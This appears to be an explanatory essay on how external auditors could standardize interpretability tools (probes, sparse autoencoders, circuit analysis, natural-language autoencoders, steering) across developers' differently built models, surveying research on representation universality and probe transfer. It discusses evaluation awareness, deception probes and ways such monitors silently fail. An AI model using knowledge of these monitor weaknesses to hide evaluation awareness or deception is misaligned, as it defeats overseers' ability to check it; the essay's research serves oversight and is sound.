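# Standardizing interpretability-based audits when each developer's AI model differs inside

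## What a mechanistic audit examines and why its tools are tied to one model

A mechanistic audit is an outside check of an AI model that uses evidence from the model's internal computation as well as from its outputs. In most safety testing, a tester only sends the model questions and grades the answers. A mechanistic auditor also records the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and tries to work out what they represent. The tools for this come from a research field called interpretability, and researchers usually build them for one model at a time, which makes it harder to hold several companies to one standard.

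The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six US developers have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. No common method exists for examining what happens inside their models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the interpretability field lacks "agreed-upon standards". They think it has plenty of methods but too few criteria for telling whether a method worked.

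Examining a model's internals is worthwhile because its answers can leave things out. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in cases where the model's written answers never mentioned a test.

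### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes what lies between the input and output words as "long lists of numbers". A token's list at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

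Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Neither part replaces the activation it receives. Each computes an update and adds it to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step like this, with h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) for the stream once attention has added its part:

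h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The activation at layer 20 is therefore the token's starting numbers plus everything twenty layers have added. This makes the residual stream convenient to read from, and most of the tools below do so.

A single number in the list seldom means anything by itself. Researchers mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a list of weights as long as the activation. To measure how strongly the concept is present, they multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add up the products. Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation. It holds in some settings but has known counterexamples.

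### Five tools

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property, such as lying, from activations. To build one, an auditor collects labeled texts (harmful and harmless requests, say), records the model's activation on each at a chosen layer, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe can then score new activations. A high score means that information about the property is present in the activation, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information, and the probe may be detecting little more than the wording of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared safety probes with a baseline that saw only the text. The probes were clearly better on XSTest, a set of prompts for testing refusals, but their advantage was much weaker on OR-Bench, another such set.

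A probe answers only the question that its builder thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that takes in an activation, rewrites it as a few active entries from a dictionary several times longer than the activation, and rebuilds the original from those entries. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, z the list of dictionary entries and D(z) the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes heavy use of the dictionary. Each entry is a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so what the auditor receives is a short list of labels for each token, and the natural conclusion is that the model was representing those concepts.

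The absence of a label is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. A latent labeled "deception" could fail in the same way, so its inactivity would not rule out deception.

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a model produces a behaviour. The analyst starts with one or more prompts that produce the behaviour and looks for a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for it. The result is a diagram whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs or concepts and whose arrows show the flow of information. If the diagram survives checks in which the analyst disables or alters the parts of the model it shows, the auditor can say how the model reached its output, which is a stronger claim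 than a probe or an SAE supports. The claim is still narrow, because most current methods explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues point out, and misleading a user takes many tokens. The diagram may also miss other routes to the same output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of the activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction match the original closely. The match is scored by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. The team's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

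The descriptions can be useful leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

But an auditor should not assume the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions can contain verifiably false claims, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that the reconstruction score does little to catch them. The study compared two NLAs trained on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one in the normal way and one starting from deliberately false descriptions. The second scored 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were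 plausible. Anthropic's much larger NLA for Opus 4.6 did better: 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details held up. The problem may therefore shrink with scale, though the larger NLA had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61.

Steering changes the model's activations and watches what happens. The auditor takes a direction Δ and adds it to the residual stream at a chosen strength α:

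h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model would normally complete with a rhyme on "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description to mention a mouse, converted the old and new descriptions into activations, and added the difference at the line break. At high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. If steering along a direction reliably changes a behaviour, the auditor has evidence that the direction helps cause it. Here steering worked about half the time. Even when steering works, the model may also represent the same concept elsewhere. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that a direction that switches refusals on and off might not be the only way the model represents refusal.

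### What differs between developers' models

All five tools work on one model's numbers or parts, and developers make different choices about both.

- Width is the number of entries in an activation. A probe with 4,096 weights cannot take in an activation with 8,192 entries.
- Depth is the number of layers. Layer 25 comes late in a model with 32 layers and early in one with 80.
- The tokenizer is the rule that cuts text into tokens. One model may treat a word as a single token where another splits it into three, so "the activation at the last token" can refer to a whole word in one model and a fragment in the other.
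- A dense model runs the same MLP for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. A circuit that runs through one of those networks has no obvious counterpart in a dense model.
- Training data affects which concepts a model learns and how it represents them. Barez and colleagues list data, architecture and the course of training among the causes of divergence.
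- The internal axes, meaning which position in the list carries what, are largely a matter of chance.

Published tools are built for specific models. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public site for trying such tools, offers one for layer 53 of Llama 70B and another for layer 41 of Gemma 27B. Even a simple probe usually needs retraining with new labels when the underlying model changes, according to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026).

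### Two models that differ only in their axes

When two models differ in width, the mismatch is obvious because a tool built for one won't run on the other. If only their axes differ, the tool still runs, so the mismatch can go unnoticed. A toy case with two numbers per activation shows why this is dangerous.

Suppose model A represents a prompt as the vector (2, 0). An auditor trains a probe on model A to detect a property and gets the weights (1, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. Its score is 1×2 + 0×0 = 2, and the auditor records that the property is present.

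Model B is model A with every internal list turned by 90 degrees. It stores the same prompt at (0, 2). Its later layers are turned to match, so where A's next layer uses the first number, B's uses the second, and the two models give the same answer to every prompt. The old probe now computes 1×0 + 0×2 = 0. This produces no error message, because the list has the right length and zero is a valid score, so the auditor records that the property is absent. The error can be worse for other prompts. One that A stores at (1, 1) is at (−1, 1) in B, so its score changes from 1 to −1.

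Real transformers permit exactly this. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved it while looking for ways to shrink models. Take any orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror image. Multiply by Q everything that writes to the residual stream, and by its inverse Qᵀ everything that reads from it. At each reading the two cancel,

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

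and the model's output stays the same. The proof needs one more ingredient. Between layers, many models rescale each activation by its length (a step called RMSNorm), and turning a list does not alter its length. Some models use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts the average of the entries. That step does depend on the axes, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but Ashkboos and colleagues showed how to rewrite such a model in RMSNorm form without changing what it computes.

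*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. The model's prediction error changed only slightly, far less than it did when the model was retrained from a different random start. The paper also found that trained models partly favour some axes, with a few positions holding unusually large values. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training. Favouring some axes still does not make position 700 mean the same thing in two models.

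The failure occurs with full-sized models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from different developers, but both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one will run on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested safety probes moved directly between the two models at layer 25 and found an average AUROC of 49.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

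Those two models also differ in tokenizer and training data, so differences in their axes may not fully explain the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though only on very small models. Its models share an architecture but come from separate training runs. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would.

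Probes can transfer between closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that, in four model families, probes from a base model kept similar accuracy on two kinds of successor to that model. This could save an auditor some work when a developer updates a model, but it does not help much across developers who each train their own base model.

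### What a standard could fix

Standardizing the tool itself, including its weights and the layer and coordinates it reads, would make audits comparable only if models share coordinates or someone supplies a reliable translation between them. In the toy case, a regulator who fixed the tool would have every auditor use the weights (1, 0), and model B would pass an audit that its identical twin fails.

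Another option is to standardize the analyst's procedure: which labelled texts to run, which layers to try, how to set the cut-off score, what text-only baseline to report, and whether to confirm a finding by steering. An analyst who follows such a procedure gets the weights (1, 0) on model A and (0, 1) on model B. Both probes score 2, so the findings agree even though the tools differ. But real procedures leave far more room for judgement than this two-number example, and a procedure is not much use as a standard if two competent people can follow it on the same model and report different findings.

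Or the regulator could let the auditor choose both the tool and the procedure, and standardize the performance required. Before an audit counts, the auditor would have to show on cases with known answers that the tool meets set thresholds, such as detecting 90% of flawed models and wrongly flagging no more than 5% of sound ones. The misplaced probe on model B would fail this test.

I think this is the most promising of the options on its face, but it moves the difficulty into the choice of test.

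Someone has to build models whose hidden flaws are known in advance, and the results generalize only if real flaws resemble the planted ones. The choice of measure also matters. If a standard had required natural-language autoencoders to reach a reconstruction score of 0.65, the one that started from false descriptions would have passed.

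## How alike separately trained models are inside

If separately trained models came to represent the same things in similar ways, an auditor could use tools built for one developer's model on another's, after some translation. Researchers call the claim that models do this representation universality. How true it is depends a lot on what "similar" means. Two models can represent the same inputs as similar (geometry) without representing the same separate concepts (features), and they can share concepts without sharing mechanisms (circuits). For example, both might place requests for bomb recipes close together without both having a direction for "this user is lying about being a chemist". Even if both have that direction, perhaps only one of them uses it in producing a refusal.

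### Geometry: which inputs sit near each other

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known universality claim. They argue that neural networks, even ones trained on different kinds of data for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects; the texts and images in the training data correspond to the shadows. One of their arguments is that fewer internal arrangements work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so more capable models should have less room to differ.

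To test this, researchers need a comparison that ignores each model's arbitrary axes. Huh and colleagues compare relations between inputs instead of the activations themselves. For every pair of inputs, they take the inner product of the two activations, the same multiply-and-add that gives a probe its score. Rotating the axes doesn't change the inner product. In the previous section, toy model A stored two prompts at (2, 0) and (1, 1), and its rotated twin B stored them at (0, 2) and (−1, 1). The inner product is 2 in both models, so this kind of measure correctly treats them as the same, even though a probe moved from one to the other fails. A high similarity score is a reason to look for a translation between two models, but it doesn't provide the translation.

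Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. Run the same n inputs through both models. For each input i, list the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in model A, N_A(i), and do the same in model B. Then count how many appear on both lists and average over all inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2 and the input is "The bank raised its rates". Model A's nearest texts are one about inflation and one about mortgages, while model B's are the same inflation text and one about a river bank. The lists share one of their two texts, so this input scores 0.5.

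Huh and colleagues used the measure on 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned Wikipedia images, giving the captions to the language models and the images to the vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

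In 2026 two groups attacked this evidence from different sides. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when nothing is similar. Their main target was centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

K_A is model A's full table of inner products, after centring. The formula treats each table as one long list and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so 1 means that the tables match up to scale. Models can appear to match by chance when activations are wide and inputs are few. The chance level of CKA grows roughly with d/n, the width of the activations divided by the number of inputs, and the comparisons with vision models used only 1,024 inputs and widths up to eight times that. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers usually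 compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two models with 32 layers each, the reported score is the highest of 1,024 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer matched their images, recomputed the whole score, including the search for the best layers, and repeated this many times. They then counted only the amount by which the original score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, whose chance level is only k/(n−1), the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall layout, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian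 Representation Hypothesis.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even the evidence from nearest neighbours. With only 1,024 inputs to choose from, the "nearest" caption may have little to do with the one in question. When they compared each input's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap held steady when they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but sort the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also checked 55 language models and found that recent ones do better on reasoning benchmarks but are no more aligned with vision models, which breaks the earlier trend.

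In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They think the studies disagree mainly because they use tests of different strength. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but the reverse is false, so the original hypothesis rests a strong claim on a weak test. Shi, Han and colleagues also found that when the shuffling correction covers a search over layers, the level it subtracts can grow with model size and erase a real trend. In one family of models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when the layers were fixed in advance at the middle or end of the model. They write that whether overall layouts converge "remains open". They attribute at least part of the collapse in neighbour overlap to the finer scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues already say that the scale is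 finer, but they think identical representations would agree at every scale.

Much of this dispute is about comparing text models with image models, so it has little bearing on audits of language models. Models that process the same kind of data look far more alike. In Koepke and colleagues' enlarged collections, pairs of such models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When six language models from different families processed long captions of photographs, the distances between captions within a category had nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is probably the most encouraging result for standardizing tools across developers.

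The score still covers only captions of photographs, and it averages over many distances, which can hide what an auditor is looking for. In the comparison of images and text, three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models could represent deception in completely different ways with little effect on such a score.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar arrangements need not mean similar content. It argues that without a stronger criterion for what an activation represents, the Platonic hypothesis may treat spurious correlation as representation. In practice, an auditor who finds that two models group the same texts together can't conclude from that what either model represents about them.

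### Features: whether the same concepts turn up

Sparse autoencoders get closer to content, since each latent comes with a description. But a latent is a direction in one model's coordinates, so measuring the angle between latents from two different models is pointless. Researchers instead compare when the latents are active. They run the same texts through both models and record the activity of latent a in model A and latent b in model B at every position t. They then compute the correlation:

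r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)² )

Here ā and b̄ are the averages. The value of r is close to 1 if, for example, both latents respond only to days of the week, and close to 0 if their activity is unrelated. Each latent in A gets the partner in B with the highest r.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched latents in this way in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs with no keyword in common among their most activating tokens, and cases in which several latents matched the same one. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%.

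They also measured whether the surviving latents stand in similar relations to each other. One measure, SVCCA, finds linear transformations that align the two sets of directions and reports how well the two sets correlate under the best ones. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B, it gave 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired latents. A stricter measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares the distances between latents. It gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. Some groups of concepts matched particularly well in two small Pythia models, where latents for emotions scored 0.83 and latents for countries 0.72. In a pair of Gemma models, however, the countries scored 0.39, which was not reliably better than shuffling them.

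The models share structure well beyond chance, but in a minority of latents that the researchers selected partly for being alike. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, found much the same for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with a peak SVCCA of 0.73 in the middle layers and weaker matches near the beginning and end. One combined group, countries and people, scored 0.03, which is worse than random pairing. Son and colleagues suggest that practitioners could develop tools on the 2B model and deploy them "unchanged" on the 9B one, but a tool that reads activations directly can't work unchanged, because the models have different widths (2,304 and 3,584).

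The bigger limitation is the choice of models in these studies, because a regulator wants to compare models from different developers, such as Gemma and Llama. Correlating activity position by position requires both models to cut text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues used only models that share a tokenizer. Their main experiments compared Pythia models with other Pythia models, Gemma with Gemma and Llama with Llama.

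In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare models from two developers, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, so differences in tokens matter less. For each model, they trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. About 11,000 latents (8%) had a partner in the other model at a correlation of 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 (21%) had one at 0.5 or more. Some of the shared latents are surprisingly specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch.

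These figures are mixed evidence that separately trained models are alike inside. Two companies' models both have a direction for milkvetch, which is remarkable, but at the stricter threshold more than nine in ten latents had no counterpart. The results also may not extend to the chat models that auditors examine, because embedding models are built to represent what a text is about, while chat models must also choose what to say next. Peng and colleagues leave tests on the residual stream to future work.

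Their paper also offers a theory of why matches occur. Suppose that every activation is a sum of a few basic concepts, or atoms, drawn from a very long list:

f(x) = A z(x)

z(x) says which atoms are present in text x, and how strongly, and the columns of A give each atom's direction in that model. A second model could then have the same z with a different A. In other words, it would have the same concepts in different coordinates. If this held for the models that companies deploy, an auditor could write one list of concepts for the whole industry and locate each one separately in each model. Peng and colleagues put forward the shared z as a hypothesis. Their 11,000 matches fit it, but so would a world in which models share some concepts and not others.

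### Disagreement that comes from the tool

Two autoencoders trained separately on the same model also have latents that don't match, so the unmatched latents across models may not come from differences between the models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. With 131,000 latents per autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The model was the same, so it can't explain the difference.

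Other settings matter at least as much. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70m and varied how many latents could be active at once. With a limit of 64, about 64% of latents reappeared under both of the other seeds, compared with 56% at a limit of 128 and 3% at 256. Most latents at 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

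The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the reconstructions were already close to the reference's with these smaller amounts of data. A standard that required good reconstruction would therefore pass autoencoders whose latents hardly overlap. Natural-language autoencoders had the same weakness.

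Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Although these models are close relatives, only 7% of the pairs survived filtering, with an SVCCA of 0.3. But the two autoencoders had different dictionary sizes and different rules for when a latent is active, so these numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

Peng and colleagues' 8% match rate across models is based on latents that are active on the same texts, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% within one model is based on latents that point in the same direction. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the models really differ. A fair test would train several autoencoders on each model with identical settings apart from the random seed, match all their latents by one rule, and measure how far the match rate between models falls below the rate between seeds.

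Some of the instability is fairly harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, changing only the random seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a close match, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared about 75% of the time, but most latents reappeared nearly always, a smaller group almost never, and few fell in between.

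Descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often concern phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable latents also did little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often, but reconstruction and next-word prediction still worsened much less than when they removed stable ones.

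They also found that the unstable latents together cover much the same region of activation space under every seed. Similarly, one surveyor might record positions on a flat map as distances north and east, and another as distances northeast and northwest. They share no axis, yet each can describe any point the other can. A seed can likewise determine the axes without changing the region they span.

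An audit standard could therefore compare regions instead of single latents. But auditors attach labels like "deception" to single latents, and there is no established way to label a region with dozens of dimensions. Alternatively, auditors could report only latents that reappear under several seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such latents and lost almost nothing in reconstruction. Lim and colleagues can predict from a single run which latents will be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, which would spare auditors some retraining.

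But "almost nothing" is an average over ordinary text. A latent that is active in only one in a million conversations would barely affect that average, yet an auditor may care about what happens in those conversations.

Researchers disagree about whether a correct dictionary exists. Paulo and Belrose think it doesn't, and regard an autoencoder's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. Peng and colleagues think one may exist and that small dictionaries merge features it would separate. In their smaller autoencoders, one latent combined mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents. If Peng and colleagues are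 right, regulators could one day specify the dictionary. But their evidence so far comes from two embedding models, while the instability appears in ordinary language models under several kinds of autoencoder. For now, an auditor would be wise to treat a single latent from a single run as a lead to investigate.

### Circuits: whether models get there the same way

Much less is known about mechanisms. In model stitching, an old test, researchers join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another with a small learned connecting layer. If the hybrid works, the second model's later layers can use the information that the first model's early layers produce. Huh and colleagues recount an experiment in which two vision models trained on different image collections could be joined this way, more easily at early layers than at late ones. Even when a hybrid works, the two original models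 may process the same information in different steps.

The clearest evidence on whether separately trained models compute in the same steps comes from tiny networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, a generalization of adding hours on a clock. All the networks learned algorithms from one family, but which ones a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

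In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) got a more troubling result from networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. Some networks place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles. Others find the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and work out the answer from its position. Small changes in the settings or the starting weights were enough to switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks ran several methods in parallel. All of them could produce the right answers, so a tester who saw only the outputs would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

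In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for a few simple tasks in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a particular job changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and it often carried over to models of other sizes. An audit standard could therefore describe a mechanism by what it does and leave each auditor to find the components that do it.

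Pythia models share an architecture and training data, however, so their agreement is roughly what one would expect even if different developers' models differed greatly. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. The tool problem also applies here, because two analysts looking for a circuit in the same model may draw different diagrams. Based on the published evidence, it is unknown whether the leading models from two companies would, for instance, recognize a test by the same mechanism.

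### Whether the shared features include the ones an auditor wants

The matches above are mostly for emotions, countries, tariffs and plants, but an auditor wants to know about lying, evaluation awareness, refusal and hidden goals. None of the headline match rates is reported separately for features like these.

The best evidence that separately trained models are alike inside concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), which Lan and colleagues cite, found directions that control refusal in 13 chat models from several developers. The directions differ from model to model, but the same method finds them, by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. This favours a standard procedure over a standard tool. Refusal may also be an unusually easy case, because every major developer deliberately trains its models to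 refuse broadly similar requests. Developers don't set out to train evaluation awareness, and two companies' models may well have acquired it in different ways or to different degrees.

The general findings about latents pull in opposite directions here. Stable latents tend to be the ones for broader meanings, and deception is certainly a broader meaning than a capital letter. On the other hand, common concepts are easier to recover than rare ones. In Peng and colleagues' theory, a dictionary with room for m latents is sure to contain a concept only if

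p ≥ C · T(m)

where p is how often the concept occurs in the training texts, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the concepts too rare to rank among the top m, and C is a constant. Their experiments agree, in that frequent latents were more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries. Texts about lying are plentiful. Moments at which a model itself is deceiving its user are, one hopes, rare in the data that anyone uses to train an autoencoder, so a dictionary might well contain a latent for the topic and none for the act. Two auditors could then find matching "deception" latents in two companies' models and both be looking at a feature for crime novels.

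Researchers could settle much of this with existing methods. They would take chat models from at least two developers and collect texts in which each model lies, tells the truth, or merely discusses lying. They would then train several autoencoders per model under different seeds and count how many of the latents that pick out the lies match, first between seeds and then between models. Because the tokenizers differ, they would have to compare activity over whole sentences rather than token by token. Finally, they would steer each model with the matched latents to see whether features that look the same also have the same effect.

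## Carrying a tool from one model to another

If two models arrange the same texts in similar ways but along different axes, an auditor may be able to translate a tool instead of rebuilding it. Suppose someone has built a probe for unsafe answers on Llama, and the audit concerns another developer's model. The auditor runs a set of texts through both models, uses the activations to work out how the two coordinate systems correspond, and applies the old probe to the new model. This doesn't require labeled examples from the new model, but the auditor does have to read its activations, so black-box access isn't enough for any of the methods below.

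Depending on the method, auditors of different models would share a list of example texts, a space into which every model's activations can be translated, or a single dictionary of latents.

### Angles to shared example texts

Anchor coordinates get around the problem of axes by describing each activation through its angles to other activations. The auditor picks a fixed set of example texts, the anchors, and runs them through every model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos measure the angle between two activations u and v as

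s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With k anchors a₁ to aₖ, the new description of a text x is the list

r(x) = [ s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ)) ]

The toy models from the first section show why this helps. Suppose Model A, which stores a prompt at (2, 0), stores two anchors at (1, 1) and (0, 3). The prompt is at 45 degrees to the first anchor and 90 degrees to the second, so its anchor coordinates are (45°, 90°). Model B, the twin with every list turned by 90 degrees, stores the prompt at (0, 2) and the anchors at (−1, 1) and (−3, 0). The angles are the same because the prompt and the anchors rotated together, so a probe that takes these angles as input gives the same score on both models. The list of angles also has k entries whatever the model's width, so a mismatch in width no longer matters.

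To deal with depth, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all L layers end to end,

g(x) = [ h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x) ]

and compute the angles between these long lists. For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 131,072 entries, but with 300 anchors the probe receives only 300 numbers. Nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

Bakker and Louizos trained a linear probe on one model, froze it and applied it to others. When they had probes from several source models, they used the one that worked best on the other source models, so they needed labels from the target only to compute the final score. They report how much of the target's own above-chance performance survives:

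share kept = (AUROC of carried probe − 50) / (AUROC of target's own anchored probe − 50)

One task was to predict, 128 tokens into a solution, whether a model would get a maths problem right. The target models' own probes averaged 81.8% and the carried probes 78.0%. Counting only the points above 50%, the carried probes kept 28.0/31.8, or 88.1%, of the performance. The share kept was 99.1% for predicting which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice quiz, 90.7% for predicting which option was correct, and 85.0% for detecting answers that a separate safety classifier had labeled unsafe.

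Those results come from fixed pools of models in which each model took a turn as the target. Bakker and Louizos then tried models from outside the pools. The table gives the AUROC of the carried probes in percent.

| Task | Targets in the pool | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: which option the model picks | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Quiz: which option is correct | 89.6 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
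| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 86.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 57.5 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 83.6 | 87.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| Maths: whether the solution will be right | 78.0 | not tested | not tested | 52.4 |

The quiz probes transferred to all three new models. The safety probes, which are closer to what an auditor wants, did much worse on two of them. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain, with standard errors of 7.5 points for Gemma and 12.6 for GPT-OSS, because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' answers were unsafe. At that rate, a test set of 200 prompts produces about two to ten unsafe answers, too few to tell whether the probe lost a modest amount of accuracy or nearly all of it.

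The maths failure is clearer. The carried probe scored close to chance on GPT-OSS, with a standard error of only 0.5 points, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5%. The information was therefore present in the model, but the carried probe missed it. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, which may partly explain the failure, but Bakker and Louizos can't separate this from other differences in design and training.

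Transfer can also fail within the pool. On one set of two-choice quiz questions, every probe transferred to the smaller of the two Llama models scored near chance, although that model's own probe worked well. That model also answered the questions worst, and probes generally transferred less well to models that were bad at the task. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 96.0% scored by the larger model's own probe, but transfer in the other direction was near chance.

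None of these tasks involves a model that lies. *Rift* (2026) gets closer, with a deception probe that uses cosines to 48 shared anchors. The probe transfers across model families and to lies from a different prompt template than the one used in training. But lying and honest prompts can differ in length, and the transfer between families became more fragile once the lengths were matched. *Rift* concludes that the effect is real but partly entangled with the structure of the prompts. An auditor who used this probe on a new model could therefore be measuring both deception and prompt structure.

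### Maps between two models

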